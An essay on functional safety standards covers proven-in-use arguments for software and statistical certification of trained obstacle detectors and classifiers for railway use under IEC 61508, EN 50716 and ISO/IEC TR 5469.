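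The earlier plants normally ran at about 100°C. When something went wrong, the temperature could reach 500°C, with corrosive substances in the air, but the operators then shut the plant down and the software restarted. In the new plant, such conditions occur for a few hours every day and are within the sensor's specification.

The replacement chips are more sensitive to the environment and report more errors. The software can handle these errors, but it has never had four at the same time. Its error log is too small for this, and the third time it happens, the log overflows and the software crashes. The sensor now fails about every two weeks, roughly 300 times as often as SIL 1 allows.

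The half-million hours were recorded accurately. The software had contained the fault all along, but the old plants never produced the conditions that triggered it, partly because each emergency ended in a restart. The assessor had judged the old and new uses "sufficiently similar", a phrase in the software part of IEC 61508 that Ladkin criticises. The supplier can correct the fault, but the count of hours then restarts at zero, because the corrected software is a new version in an environment where the old one failed.

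A real example is the loss of the European rocket Ariane 5, which Ladkin's talk attributes to one input that took values outside the range seen in earlier use. All the redundant computer channels ran the same routine, which raised an error that nobody had planned for.

### What the standards require

IEC 61508 does not insist on identical conditions. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023), guidance from an industry group, lists the minimum evidence that a user needs:

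- the recorded hours in use, and a formal system for collecting failure data that separates safe failures from dangerous ones;
- evidence that the old and new applications are "clearly comparable";
- a record of firmware revisions, and evidence of how the manufacturer manages quality and product changes;
- an assessment of whether the data support the intended use, with regular reviews of the data.

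The user remains responsible even if a supplier makes the assessment. If the old and new environments differ, the standard requires an analysis of the effects, though Analog Devices notes that it gives no guidance on which differences matter. A help page from the automation company Omron, *Can an E/E/PE safety-related system contain hardware and/or software*, calls for analysis and testing as well as historical data when conditions differ. A proven-in-use claim also does not replace the calculation of random hardware failures, so the client would still have to provide that calculation for the computer that runs the operating system.

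The standard had an additional gap for software. The 2010 edition of its software part refers to another part for proven-in-use requirements, but that part covers complete systems and excludes software. In 2013 a German committee, advised by Littlewood, drafted about three pages of replacement text. Ladkin explained at the time that the text aimed to ensure that the relevant statistical properties of the future use were identical to those of the recorded use. The IEC published the resulting technical specification, IEC TS 61508-3-1, in July 2016 and intended it to replace the old requirements in a later edition of the software part.

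The specification applies only to SIL 1 and SIL 2, so no number of failure-free hours could qualify the operating system for SIL 3 under it. At the lower levels, the claimant has to document every combination of input data, order of execution and timing that the claim covers. Each combination in the intended use must have occurred in the previous use with the same relative frequency. The hardware and the pattern of demands must be identical in both uses. The claimant also has to test the software together with its hardware and estimate how much confidence each test provides.

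Few candidates meet these conditions. Ladkin (2013), in the email discussion *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, reported that most participants doubted that companies would have good enough data even for SIL 2. The specification does helpfully suggest dividing the input data into classes. For a camera function, "the same relative frequency" can only refer to classes such as fog or darkness, because individual images do not recur. According to the IEC's catalogue, the text is to remain unchanged until 2027.

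The proven-in-use clause of ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, requires fewer hours because it accepts 70% confidence. Showing a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour takes 12 million failure-free hours, compared with 30 million at 95% confidence under IEC 61508. A fleet of 30,000 cars, each driven for 400 hours a year, would reach 12 million hours in one year. But a component that fails at twice the permitted rate has a 9% chance of passing the 12-million-hour test by luck, compared with 0.25% for the 30-million-hour test.

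The two standards also use the result differently. Analog Devices explains that IEC 61508 uses it as evidence against systematic faults, while ISO 26262 uses it to show that random and systematic failures together are rare enough. Neither approach makes up for a record from the wrong conditions. The sensor's record had this problem even at 99% confidence, because it came from plants that shut down in an emergency.

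### Decades without failure in reactor software

In *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, an email to a system safety mailing list, Loebl (2013) describes a claim based on a much longer operating history. Between 2008 and 2010, Loebl worked in a group advising the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An American company and its partner wanted to use their software in new power reactors, arguing that it had operated for four or five decades without a failure. Loebl's task was to search the literature for reasons to accept or reject this argument. He does not name the company or give the outcome.

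One installation running continuously for fifty years accumulates 438,000 hours, enough for SIL 1 at 95% confidence but not for SIL 2. SIL 2 would take seven such installations, and SIL 3 nearly seventy. If the software shuts down the reactor in an emergency, the evidence depends on how many times it had to act. At one demand a year, fifty years without failure show only that it fails on fewer than about 6% of demands. Showing that such a function meets Ladkin's target of 999 successes in 1,000 demands takes about 3,000 demands without failure, most of which would have to come from tests. The computers and software versions are also likely to have changed over several decades, which would divide the operating history into shorter ones.

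Loebl shared working notes, mostly quotations from other authors, that raise a different kind of doubt. Software can perform exactly as specified and still cause an accident, and the notes list Ariane 5 as an example. A failure-free record measured against a faulty specification would not reveal this problem.

A participant in the *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"* discussion went further and argued that operating hours have no bearing on software safety, because a systematic fault can lie dormant for a thousand hours or a million. But where triggers occur at random in service, a long failure-free record makes frequent triggers unlikely. The objection is a good reason to examine the input conditions as well as the record.

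Ladkin's talk makes the opposite case with a lift in a mine. Its safety software has run for fifteen years without failing, but lacks the documentation that IEC 61508 now requires. The alternative is new software with perfect documentation, making its first trip. Most passengers would probably choose the old software, and with good reason, because the lift, the shaft and the way people use them have stayed much the same. The reactor company, by contrast, was proposing to put its software into new reactors.

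In the same discussion, Martyn Thomas (2013) proposed a way to handle claims that turn out to be wrong. After any failure or change, a safety assessor would have to certify whether the safety case (the documented argument that the system is safe) still held. If it did not, the owner would have to show safety by other means or withdraw the system. The owner would bear the risk of a false claim and have less reason to conceal a failure.

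### Whether the inputs must be identical

Ladkin refuses any relaxation because software behaves discontinuously. A small change in one input can switch a program from correct to incorrect behaviour, so a small change in the operational profile may have a large effect. The maintenance mode shows how this can happen.

However, a failure probability is a sum over many inputs, and it changes less abruptly than the response to any one of them. With D again the set of dangerous inputs, let Q be the recorded profile and Q′ the new one. If turning Q into Q′ means replacing a share d of the inputs, then

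Q′(D) ≤ Q(D) + d.

In the worst case, the function fails on every replaced input. The maintenance example is consistent with this bound. It changes only one hour in 10,000, but that is 1,000 times the SIL 3 limit of one failure in 10 million hours.

A stricter target therefore requires the two profiles to be more similar. The obstacle detector, which meets an obstacle every 1,000 hours, may miss one in a hundred at SIL 1. If it detects 375 representative obstacles without a miss, its miss rate is below 0.8% at 95% confidence. Up to 0.2% of encounters can then be of a kind absent from the record, even if the detector misses all of them. At SIL 3 it may miss only one obstacle in 10,000, so the unfamiliar encounters would have to make up less than 0.01% of the total, which hardly anyone could establish for an open railway line.

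A second bound helps when the conditions are familiar but occur in different proportions. If no input is more than r times as common in the new use as in the old, then

Q′(D) ≤ r × Q(D).

If no condition becomes more than twice as common, twice as much failure-free evidence will support the original claim. Ladkin and Littlewood cite a 2002 paper by Bishop on rescaling reliability bounds for a new operational profile, so the idea is already known in their field.

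No two uses are literally "identical". No finite comparison can prove that two distributions are the same, and next year's traffic and weather on the same line will differ from this year's. Every proven-in-use argument therefore tolerates some difference, and it is better to estimate its size than to declare two uses "sufficiently similar". For the operating system at SIL 3, the strict view applies in practice because the client cannot estimate the difference to within the small margin allowed, although an estimate is often feasible at SIL 1.

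### A trained model on a new line, in a new season or with a new camera

Suppose a detector has encountered 3,000 people and objects on one line without missing any. The record supports a miss rate below 0.1% per encounter. With one encounter per 1,000 hours, a 0.1% miss rate means 10^-6 misses per hour, the upper limit of SIL 2. The railway now wants to use the same frozen model on a second line, where far more of the encounters happen after dark.

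| Condition | Encounters in the record | Share on the old line | Share on the new line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 2,940 | 98% | 70% |
| Darkness | 60 | 2% | 30% |

Sixty successes in darkness are compatible with a miss rate of up to 5% there. This hardly matters on the old line, because so few encounters happen in darkness. On the new line, the detector could miss 30% × 5% = 1.5% of all obstacles, 15 times the old figure. The record that supported SIL 2 on the old line doesn't support even SIL 1 on the new one, although the model is the same and has never failed.

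The railway can keep its existing record and add to it. Another 30 encounters in darkness without a miss would bring the possible miss rate in darkness down to 3.3% and the overall rate to 1%, the limit for SIL 1. Another 840 would restore SIL 2. Under a rule that required identical profiles, the railway would have to discard the record and collect 3,000 new encounters.

This calculation assumes that darkness on the new line resembles darkness on the old one. If the new line has unlit stations, or signal gantries that are new to the model, the division into two classes is too coarse. The classes also cover only the influences somebody has thought of. A model may rely on a background feature that is always present on the old line, as the jammed software relied on GPS. Testers can look for such dependencies by changing things that should not matter.

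A new season can introduce a condition in which the detector has no record. If it has run only from April to September and snow then accounts for 5% of winter encounters, it could, in the worst case, miss every encounter in snow, which is five times what SIL 1 allows. About 15 successes in snow would bring snow's contribution to the failure rate below 1%. So few are enough because snow is fairly rare, but 15 encounters can hardly represent falling snow, lying snow and low sun on a white background.

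Changing the camera is harder to handle, because it alters every image. A different lens, resolution or mounting height may affect the model in both daylight and darkness, so reweighting the old classes does not help. The railway could mount both cameras on the same trains and check whether the model ever misses an obstacle with the new camera that it detects with the old one. But showing that this happens in fewer than 1% of encounters takes about 300 encounters without such a miss, as many as a fresh SIL 1 test of the new camera.

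## What industrial and railway standards say about AI above SIL 1

If a railway collected 30 million failure-free hours with an unchanged obstacle detector, it would meet the SIL 2 requirement in Annex D of IEC 61508 at 95% confidence. Its safety assessor could still object, because the standards also grade development techniques, and artificial intelligence has the worst grade, "not recommended", for most or all SILs.

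This limit is separate from the statistical one. A larger fleet has more encounters, so testing on it can demonstrate a lower failure rate. The grade depends only on the technique and the SIL, so more hours don't improve it. For a fleet of ordinary size, both limits fall just above SIL 1 under IEC 61508, but this is a coincidence, because nobody derived the grade from failure-free hours. A developer whose function needs only SIL 1 still has to show that it fails rarely enough.

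### The entry in IEC 61508

Table A.2 in Part 3 of IEC 61508, which covers software, lists "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" as a technique for software architecture. The table gives no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1, and rates it "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. Engineers often leave out the words "fault correction". Analog Devices' blog post *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* presents the entry as guidance on AI in general.

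*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Braband of the train manufacturer Siemens Mobility and Schäbe of the assessment company TÜV Rheinland, argues that the entry covers only the kind of AI described in Part 7. The paper quotes that description, which is of AI that forecasts and corrects faults and supports maintenance and supervision. The next entry in the table, dynamic reconfiguration, has the same grades. Both entries concern a control system that changes its behaviour in response to its own faults, which makes it unpredictable. A model that performs the safety function itself is not there to respond to such faults.

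Part 7 also supports them. It assumes that the rules of such an AI can come directly from the specification and that engineers can check them against it. This assumption fits the hand-written expert systems of the 1980s much better than a trained model.

The argument is a convincing reading of one entry, but it does not qualify a model for SIL 2, because the rest of the standard still applies. *Functional Safety and AI Systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024), a technical report by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, reviews each technique in Part 3. Coding standards work for the software libraries beneath a model but are very difficult to apply to the model itself, and formal verification is hardly possible for a whole AI system. Even the safety requirements are hard to write. For example, "Detect all pedestrians" does not specify whether a person in a wheelchair counts.

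Unpredictability is also a fair objection to a detector. Braband and Schäbe respond that the detector's behaviour has to be statistically predictable, which means someone has to establish its failure probability.

### The railway standard covers every SIL

Railway software has its own standard, EN 50716, which CENELEC published in November 2023 to replace two older ones. Accounts of what the railway standards allow for AI disagree. *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control* (Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska, 2022) cites earlier work according to which the standards for train control expressly forbid AI above SIL 1. The software company Critical Software, in a summary of its white paper *AI in Railway Software*, states that EN 50716 prohibits AI at any SIL.

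| Standard | Entry | SIL 1 | SIL 2 to SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508-3, Table A.2 | Artificial intelligence – fault correction | No recommendation | Not recommended |
| EN 50716, Table A.3 | Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning | Not recommended | Not recommended |

The railway standard, EN 50716, therefore discourages AI at every SIL. It makes no recommendation either way at Basic Integrity, the class below SIL 1. It gives each technique the same grade at SIL 1 and SIL 2, so it could not set a threshold between them. Haxthausen and colleagues wrote before EN 50716 appeared, but anyone who repeats "above SIL 1" for railway software today is using the threshold from IEC 61508.

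Braband and Schäbe's argument does not apply to the railway entry, because that entry names machine learning without mentioning fault correction, and the annex it refers to discusses trained software that performs a function within the system.

### What "not recommended" obliges a developer to do

Critical Software is right about the levels, but "prohibits" is too strong. EN 50716's five grades are mandatory, highly recommended, recommended, no recommendation and not recommended, and none of them means forbidden. A developer who uses a "not recommended" technique must explain why in the software quality assurance plan or a document it refers to. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique has a similar duty. Omron describes the same arrangement for the techniques in Part 2 of IEC 61508.

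Convincing the assessor is harder than writing the explanation. EN 50716 lists approved combinations of techniques. At SIL 1 and SIL 2, for example, a developer can combine defensive programming, fully defined interfaces, a structured methodology and one further technique, such as fault detection. The assessor must accept an approved combination and check only that the developer has applied it correctly. The developer must justify any other combination, and the assessor decides whether to accept it. No approved combination includes machine learning, so a developer with a trained model depends on the assessor's judgement.

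It makes sense to seek that judgement early. From SIL 1 upwards, the person responsible for validation must agree the validation plan with the assessor. They can use the plan to settle the number of test encounters, the mix of conditions and the permitted number of misses before testing begins.

An annex to EN 50716 indicates what the explanation has to address. It lists four problems that CENELEC was not confident anyone could solve with existing techniques or those under development:

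- The training data may lack situations that occur in service.
- Testers cannot analyse the structure of the trained software, so they do not know how much of it their tests cover, and static analysis cannot fill the gap.
- The model generalises to cases that nobody specified, which makes it hard to check that it has learned the correct function.
- Small changes to an image can completely change the model's answer, because the model relies on correlations and not on causes.

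Statistical testing helps with the first three. If a detector finds 300 representative obstacles without a miss, its miss rate is probably below 1%, whether the remaining misses come from gaps in the training data or from a badly learned function. The tester doesn't need to know how much of the model's structure the test covered. But the result doesn't apply when someone deliberately alters what the camera sees, because an attacker's choices don't follow the operational profile. The annex does not discuss statistical testing as a substitute for the missing analysis, and it concludes that there is no generally recognised good practice yet.

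A developer can also avoid the entry by claiming only Basic Integrity for the model. Suppose the developer claims a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour for the detector, ten times the upper limit of SIL 1. With one encounter every 1,000 hours, the detector may miss one obstacle in ten. About 30 successful encounters can demonstrate that rate. But to reach a tolerable hazard rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, independent barriers would have to stop 999 of every 1,000 misses from becoming hazardous, so most of the safety case would be about the barriers.

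### The draft amendment of 2026

In April 2026, CENELEC circulated a draft amendment to EN 50716, with comments due by 26 June and publication planned for April 2027. The draft leaves the grades for AI unchanged and adds no technical requirements. It mainly clarifies that the table of architecture techniques applies to software that runs in service, and not directly to support tools or to the production of source code and application data.

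Under the draft, engineers could use a language model to help write code for a SIL 4 signalling function if they follow the rules for tools, but a trained obstacle detector would remain "not recommended" even at SIL 1. This difference makes sense because engineers can review and test generated code before it runs, whereas nobody reviews a detector's output before a driverless train acts on it. For tools that run in the cloud, the draft advises developers to record the versions of models and data and to consider keeping local copies, so that they can reproduce a result years later.

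The draft still lists the four unsolved problems but drops a 2023 statement that only industries without rigorous software verification had built AI components into their products. CENELEC says it is cautious because there are no mature, widely accepted standards for verifying AI in safety-critical uses, which makes less restrictive rules difficult for now. Any relaxation of the railway rules therefore depends partly on the general standards.

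### Classes of AI in ISO/IEC TR 5469

As a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469 offers guidance and sets no requirements. It sorts AI by how a system uses it and by how well engineers can verify it. The usage levels are:

- A: the AI is part of the safety-related system, either making automated decisions (A1) or not, for example in diagnostics (A2).
- B: developers use the AI only while building the system.
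- C: the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for instance by changing how often the function has to act.
- D: the AI cannot affect the safety function, because the design keeps them apart.

The second scale has three classes. Existing functional safety standards are sufficient for class I. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For class III, nobody knew of sufficient methods when the report appeared. Deep learning models are likely to belong to class II or III. A neural network that stops a driverless train is therefore in class II at best, and its usage level is A1. At usage levels A to C, the scheme allows only models that finish learning before they enter service.

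The report accepts statistical evidence. Tests cannot give a hard upper limit on a model's error rate, but they can give a confidence limit if the test data are similar enough to the data in service. The amount of test data should depend on the failure probability the risk analysis requires and the complexity of the environment, among other things. The report's passages on test data and statistical evaluation give no target failure rate or minimum number of tests. The assessment steps it suggests closely resemble those of Braband and Schäbe, but omit their proposal to give the model part of the system's failure budget.

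The report recommends including rare but dangerous events in the data more often than they occur in service, but a tester who did this and simply counted successes would overstate the result. Suppose fog accounts for 1% of encounters in service and a tester raises its share to 20% of a 300-encounter test. Encounters in clear air are then 1.24 times as common in service as in the test, so 300 successes support a miss rate of 1.24% instead of 1%. About 70 more encounters in the same mix would restore the 1% claim. That is a modest amount of extra testing, given that the original 300 encounters include 60 in fog instead of three.

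### TS 22440 and the next edition of IEC 61508

ISO and IEC are turning the report into a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which can contain requirements. DIN, the German standards institute, describes Part 1 as requirements to be used alongside the applicable functional safety standards. The *New Work Item Proposal* published by BSI, the British standards body, describes Part 2 as guidance. Part 3 gives examples and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute.

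The third edition of IEC 61508 is to use the same classes. The draft scope of Part 1 published by BSI says that the standard applies on its own to class I and in combination with TS 22440 to class II. It does not mention class III, but the draft scope of Part 3, also from BSI, does, so the two drafts did not yet agree. The entry on AI and fault correction is also under review. If the Part 1 wording is kept, a developer will mainly have to show that a model belongs in class II by identifying verification methods that are good enough for its task.

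Part 2 of the new edition reached the formal approval stage on 29 May 2026, according to the Albanian standards directorate. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the whole edition. The IEC says the new Part 7 will also revise Annex D, the source of the table of failure-free hours, with new wording, explanations and examples.

The published scopes of these drafts set no numerical target or sample size for a trained model. A developer still has to take the target from the risk analysis and the SIL bands, then calculate the number of tests from that target.

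### The French safety authority's conditions

In a 2023 note, EPSF requires a subsystem containing a trained model to be certifiable, reproducible and auditable, but it does not grade techniques by SIL. The note offers first ideas from a body that admits it has no expertise in machine learning, and French railway rules contained no requirements on the subject at the time. Its conditions still matter in practice to anyone collecting test evidence.

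The subsystem can be certified only if the accuracy of each output has been demonstrated within a stated scope of use. EPSF counts an output as accurate only if it is correct and arrives in time, so testers must record a miss when the detector recognises a person too late for the train to react. The validation tests must also use the train's hardware configuration, so results from a faster laboratory computer would not be enough.

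EPSF wants a frozen model for reproducibility. It also requires a robust recorder for the inputs, and the developer must justify where in the processing chain it records them. If it stores only the processed images that reach the model, investigators may not notice that an earlier step erased an obstacle.

Recordings can also make an operating history more credible. Without them, if a detector missed a person who then stepped off the track, the railway would count that hour as failure-free. But the recordings help only if someone, or an independent system, searches them for missed obstacles.

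An AI function is auditable if people with suitable skills and tools can explain a particular output. After an accident, they may have to decide quickly whether to suspend every identical subsystem. If a hundred trains share one frozen model, suspending it also stops all of them from accumulating operating hours. An explanation can show which conditions need more tests, though it does not lower the failure rate.

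Even when the model only advises the driver, the railway still needs evidence of how often the model misses a person on the track, unless the driver is watching the track independently. Braband and Schäbe expect that an assistance system normally needs no SIL if a human can always override it. But EPSF points out that an operator can question a warning only if it appears.

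## Braband and Schäbe's proposal for neural networks on the railway

A developer who wants a neural network to make safety decisions on a railway has to convince an assessor, and no standard sets out which arguments are enough. Braband and Schäbe, one from a manufacturer and the other from an assessment company, outlined a safety case in the 2020 paper that also examines the IEC 61508 entry on AI. They developed it in *The application of artificial intelligence in railway technology for safety-relevant applications* (2022). The 2022 article covers networks that stop learning before they enter service and that classify something, such as a signal as red or green, with no human to overrule them. They would rather work with the existing standards than wait for new ones.

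### Separate proofs for the computer and the decisions

The hardware and the software go through the usual process. The developer demonstrates the required SIL and failure rate for them, validates the function inside the complete system and runs it for a trial period. Braband and Schäbe expect the software requirements to be easy to meet, because a trained network is in principle a fairly simple formula. With one hidden layer of N nodes, it is

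F(x) = v₁φ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + v_Nφ(w_N·x + b_N),

where x is the input, φ is a fixed function, and training sets the numbers v, w and b. An engineer can check that the code computes this sum correctly. The tools that found the numbers may also be relevant to safety, in which case the assessor has to look at them too.

None of this shows that the numbers are good, so Braband and Schäbe give the network's wrong decisions their own share of the TFFR. In the 2020 paper, they illustrate this with a SIL 1 function that may fail on at most one demand in ten. They allot 0.05 to hardware failures and 0.05 to the AI.

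Braband and Schäbe justify the share by calling AI non-deterministic. A frozen network is deterministic, but the share still makes sense because the network's next input is random.

If a limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour is split evenly between the hardware and the model, the model's share is 5 × 10⁻⁶, and the failure-free hours needed at 95% confidence double from 300,000 to 600,000. If the hardware fails only once in a million hours, the model's share can be 9 × 10⁻⁶, and about 333,000 hours are enough. A test of the whole system on its real hardware needs no split, because it counts every dangerous failure whatever the cause.

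Giving the model a share also means accepting that it makes mistakes, including some that the railway already knows about. In the 2022 article, Braband and Schäbe ask whether a railway may put a system into service knowing that it reacts wrongly to certain data. The railway could exclude those data and anything similar from the permitted use, or insist on a validation without errors. But a rule against all errors would cause trouble as soon as one occurred in the trial period or in service, so they think the railway will probably have to tolerate some. It can still act on a known error, for example by removing an advertising hoarding if a detector misses people who stand in front of it.

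### The statistical route

One way to establish the rate of wrong decisions is to treat the network as a black box. The developer trains it, freezes it and tests it on a very large sample of data for which the correct decisions are known. The data can come from simulation or from shadow operation, in which the network runs without controlling anything. If all n decisions are correct, the probability of a wrong decision is at most 3/n with 95% confidence. Braband and Schäbe regard this as equivalent to a proven-in-use argument if the test is long enough and representative.

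Braband and Schäbe limit the route to low safety levels, such as SIL 1. Above that, they say, the permitted failure rates are usually too low to demonstrate through tests or operating experience, and an analytical proof will usually be necessary. The 2022 article gives no number of hours. The 2020 paper gives 3 × 10⁶ failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 3 × 10⁸ for SIL 4. These figures are inconsistent, because the permitted failure rate falls by a factor of a thousand from SIL 1 to SIL 4, while the hours rise only by a factor of a hundred. The SIL 1 figure is based on the strictest failure rate in its band, as in Annex D, and the SIL 4 figure on the most lenient.

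In 2020 Braband and Schäbe concluded that so many hours are hard to collect and that the safety case therefore has to rest on an analysis of the model. Two years later they considered the statistical approach feasible, especially where a system can collect the data automatically. For SIL 1 the later view is more convincing, because the number of hours they had considered hard to collect was ten times what the least strict end of the SIL 1 range requires.

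Rare events remain hard to collect, and Braband and Schäbe discuss several ways to enlarge a sample in their 2022 article. Bootstrapping, which draws new samples from the old one, adds little because every case in them has already been tested. Fitting a statistical model to the data and simulating from it works only if the model is suitable. They also suggest recombining parts of recordings, for example by placing a recorded pedestrian in front of a background from another recording.

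Recombining 300 walkers with 100 backgrounds makes 30,000 scenes. This is a good check for confusing backgrounds, but it still tests only 300 walkers. If one person in 500 wears a type of coat that the network cannot recognise, there is a 55% chance that the coat appears in none of the scenes.

The sample also has to be representative. Braband and Schäbe remark that ensuring this can sometimes require such thorough data analysis that a good statistical model might be easier to produce than a trained and tested AI. They ask for clear rules on outliers, forbid the use of training data for validation, and require that the operating environment does not change.

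### The analytical route and the "left" or "right" example

For higher SILs, Braband and Schäbe want a model of the process that generates the data, an idea they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. They point out that safety proofs for data transmission and computer architectures succeed because engineers have found sensible models of both. Sensor data may also be suitable for modelling, since physics gives them some structure. Neural networks are difficult to explain, so older methods such as support vector machines may have an advantage.

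The 2020 paper works through a deliberately simple case. A system measures one number X for each object and has to decide whether the object belongs to the class "left" or "right". In each class the measurements follow a normal distribution, with mean m_L and spread (standard deviation) σ_L for left objects, and m_R and σ_R for right ones. The system answers "left" if X is at most a threshold z and "right" otherwise. The two error probabilities are

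α = 1 − Φ((z − m_L)/σ_L), for a left object classified as right, and

β = Φ((z − m_R)/σ_R), for a right object classified as left,

where Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below u.

Suppose X is a position in millimetres, the means are −42.65 and +42.65, both spreads are 10, and the threshold is 0. The threshold is then 4.265 spreads from each mean, and each error has a probability of 10⁻⁵. If only classifying a left object as right is dangerous, small changes have the following effect.

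| Situation | Probability of the dangerous error |
|---|---|
| Threshold exactly halfway | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Threshold 1 mm too far left | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Threshold 2 mm too far left | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Threshold 5 mm too far left | 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Threshold 10 mm too far left | 55 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Threshold halfway, spread 11 mm instead of 10 mm | 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

The 1 mm shift is little more than 1% of the distance between the means, yet it raises the dangerous error by more than half. The harmless error falls at the same time, so the total rises by only a tenth and the shift is hard to see in the overall accuracy. If the system learns its threshold as the midpoint between the averages of 100 left and 100 right examples, the threshold will be off by more than 1 mm about one time in six. A designer can also deliberately move the threshold 5 mm to the right, which cuts the dangerous error to about 10⁻⁶ but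 raises the harmless one to 8 × 10⁻⁵.

To allow for limited training data, Braband and Schäbe replace the estimated means and spreads with unfavourable confidence limits. Suppose 100 left examples have an average of −42.65 mm and a spread of 10 mm. The 95% limits are then −41.0 mm and 11.3 mm, which give a dangerous error of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, fifteen times the plain estimate. This calculation should follow the paper's text rather than its printed formulas for the means. In the text, the left mean correctly gets an upper limit, but the formula subtracts the allowance instead of adding it, which makes the dangerous error look a third as large.

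They then add 2γ to α, where γ is the chance that a confidence limit is wrong. Their SIL 1 share of 0.05 allows α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125. A share of 10⁻⁵ would require γ below 5 × 10⁻⁶, or more than 99.9995% confidence in each limit. The statistical route uses 95% confidence and does not add the remaining 5%. Adding it would use up the whole share of 0.05 and leave nothing for the network's mistakes. A developer who compares results from the two routes should therefore treat the chance of a wrong confidence limit the same way in both.

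The analytical route can give a much tighter bound from the same data. With 10,000 left examples and 97.5% confidence in each limit, the bound on the dangerous error is 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. Just counting 10,000 correct decisions gives a bound of 3 × 10⁻⁴, and it would take more than 200,000 correct decisions to match the analytical result.

This gain depends on knowing the shape of the distribution, and Braband and Schäbe call the example academic because they assume they know it. Suppose one left measurement in 1,000 comes from a dirty sensor with a spread of 30 mm. The true dangerous error is then nearly 9 × 10⁻⁵, six times the bound. Only about ten of the 10,000 examples would come from the dirty sensor, most of them within 30 mm of the mean, where clean measurements also fall. The estimated spread would rise from 10 mm to 10.04 mm, which a developer could easily overlook, and the calculation would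 still give a bound close to 10⁻⁵.

### From an hourly limit to a limit per decision

The railway's limit applies to an hour, whereas 3/n applies to a decision. A network that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. If they are independent and each wrong one is a dangerous failure, a limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour becomes

10⁻⁵ / 36,000 ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per decision.

At this pace, the left-or-right system, with its error of 10⁻⁵, would misclassify an object about every three hours if it saw only left objects. To meet the limit, the means would have to be 62 mm from the threshold instead of 42.65 mm. In this calculation, the extra 19 mm makes the system 36,000 times safer. This holds only if the normal curve is still accurate more than six standard deviations from the mean, where it would take billions of measurements to see a single example.

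Counting decisions instead of hours does not shorten a test either. Demonstrating a failure probability of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per decision requires about 10¹⁰ correct decisions, which at ten a second take the same 300,000 hours as before.

Neighbouring decisions are not independent, however. In a tenth of a second a person on the track barely moves, so the next image is almost the same as the last. Braband and Schäbe expect a network that gets one data set wrong to get a similar one wrong with high probability. Mistakes therefore come in runs. If a run contains m wrong decisions on average and counts as one dangerous failure, then

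dangerous failures per hour = 36,000 × p / m,

where p is the proportion of wrong decisions. With runs of five seconds, m is 50, and the permitted p rises from 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.4 × 10⁻⁸.

This does not help the developer, because correct decisions also come in runs. The evidence per decision shrinks by the same factor as the limit relaxes, so the test still takes about 300,000 hours. Longer-lasting influences are a bigger problem. If dirt stays on a lens for a month, it affects every image from that month, and a short test with few lenses may contain no independent evidence about dirt.

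Assuming independence can also make a system look much safer than it is. Suppose a train brakes if the network recognises a person in at least one of 50 successive images, and the network misses the person in 1% of images. If the misses were independent, the chance of overlooking the person would be 10⁻¹⁰⁰. But if one person in 1,000 is lying down in a position that the network never recognises, the chance is at least 10⁻³.

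Counting encounters is therefore better for an obstacle detector, because the railway then does not need to know how similar successive images are. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railway applications, concludes that the 80–99% accuracy typical of AI models falls short of the tolerable hazard rates. Whether it does depends on whether accuracy is measured per image or per encounter. An accuracy of 99% per image means six errors a minute at ten images a second. An accuracy of 99% per encounter would be at the edge of SIL 1 on a line with one obstacle every 1,000 hours.

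### What approximation theorems leave open

For real networks, Braband and Schäbe (2020) turn for support to the universal approximation theorems, one of which Cybenko proved in 1989. In the version they use, a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired if its number of nodes, N, is large enough. They suggest choosing a single-layer network and using a convergence criterion to make N large enough. The developer would also have to justify the assumption that a continuous function can separate the classes.

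The theorem proves that suitable numbers v, w and b exist, but not that training will find them. *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (2025) distinguishes the approximation error, the smallest error a given type of network can achieve, from the generalisation error, which comes from training on a limited number of samples. Cybenko's theorem covers only the approximation error, but passengers are exposed to both.

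More data close the gap more slowly than one might hope. In *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021) proved that even when networks can approximate a class of functions well, an algorithm that sees only sample points, as the usual training methods do, cannot in general achieve the same accuracy at the same rate. Their result concerns the hardest functions in a class, so recognising a red signal may be easier, but a developer who relies on that would have to show it.

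Overlapping classes cause errors that no network, however large, can remove. In the left-or-right example, even the ideal threshold misclassifies one left object in 100,000, because some left objects produce the same measurements as right ones. A second sensor might help.

Braband and Schäbe recognise that a good fit to the training data isn't enough, because one misclassified training point near the boundary may belong to a region of wrong answers. They require either perfect classification of the training data or a well-founded calculation of the error probability. Perfect classification is the weaker safeguard, because a sufficiently flexible network can memorise its training points and still be wrong between them. The safety case needs the calculation, but the 2020 paper does not supply one for an ordinary camera network.

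### Later work on the proposal

The 2020 paper ended with a challenge to provide a safety argument for a classifier, given points on a plane in two classes but no knowledge of how they arose. Siemens turned this into a student competition in 2021. An assessor secretly chose a region of a square and a probability distribution, then generated labelled points. The teams had to train a classifier and justify an upper bound on the probability that it misclassifies the next point. The organisers suggested that a bound of 10⁻³ or lower could be enough for some safety-related uses.

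The competition drew 32 entries, and no team could justify a bound that met the target. In more than half the cases, the classifier did worse on new points than its team had predicted. The task was only to classify points on a plane, with correct labels and an unchanging distribution, so a camera on a train is very unlikely to be easier to analyse.

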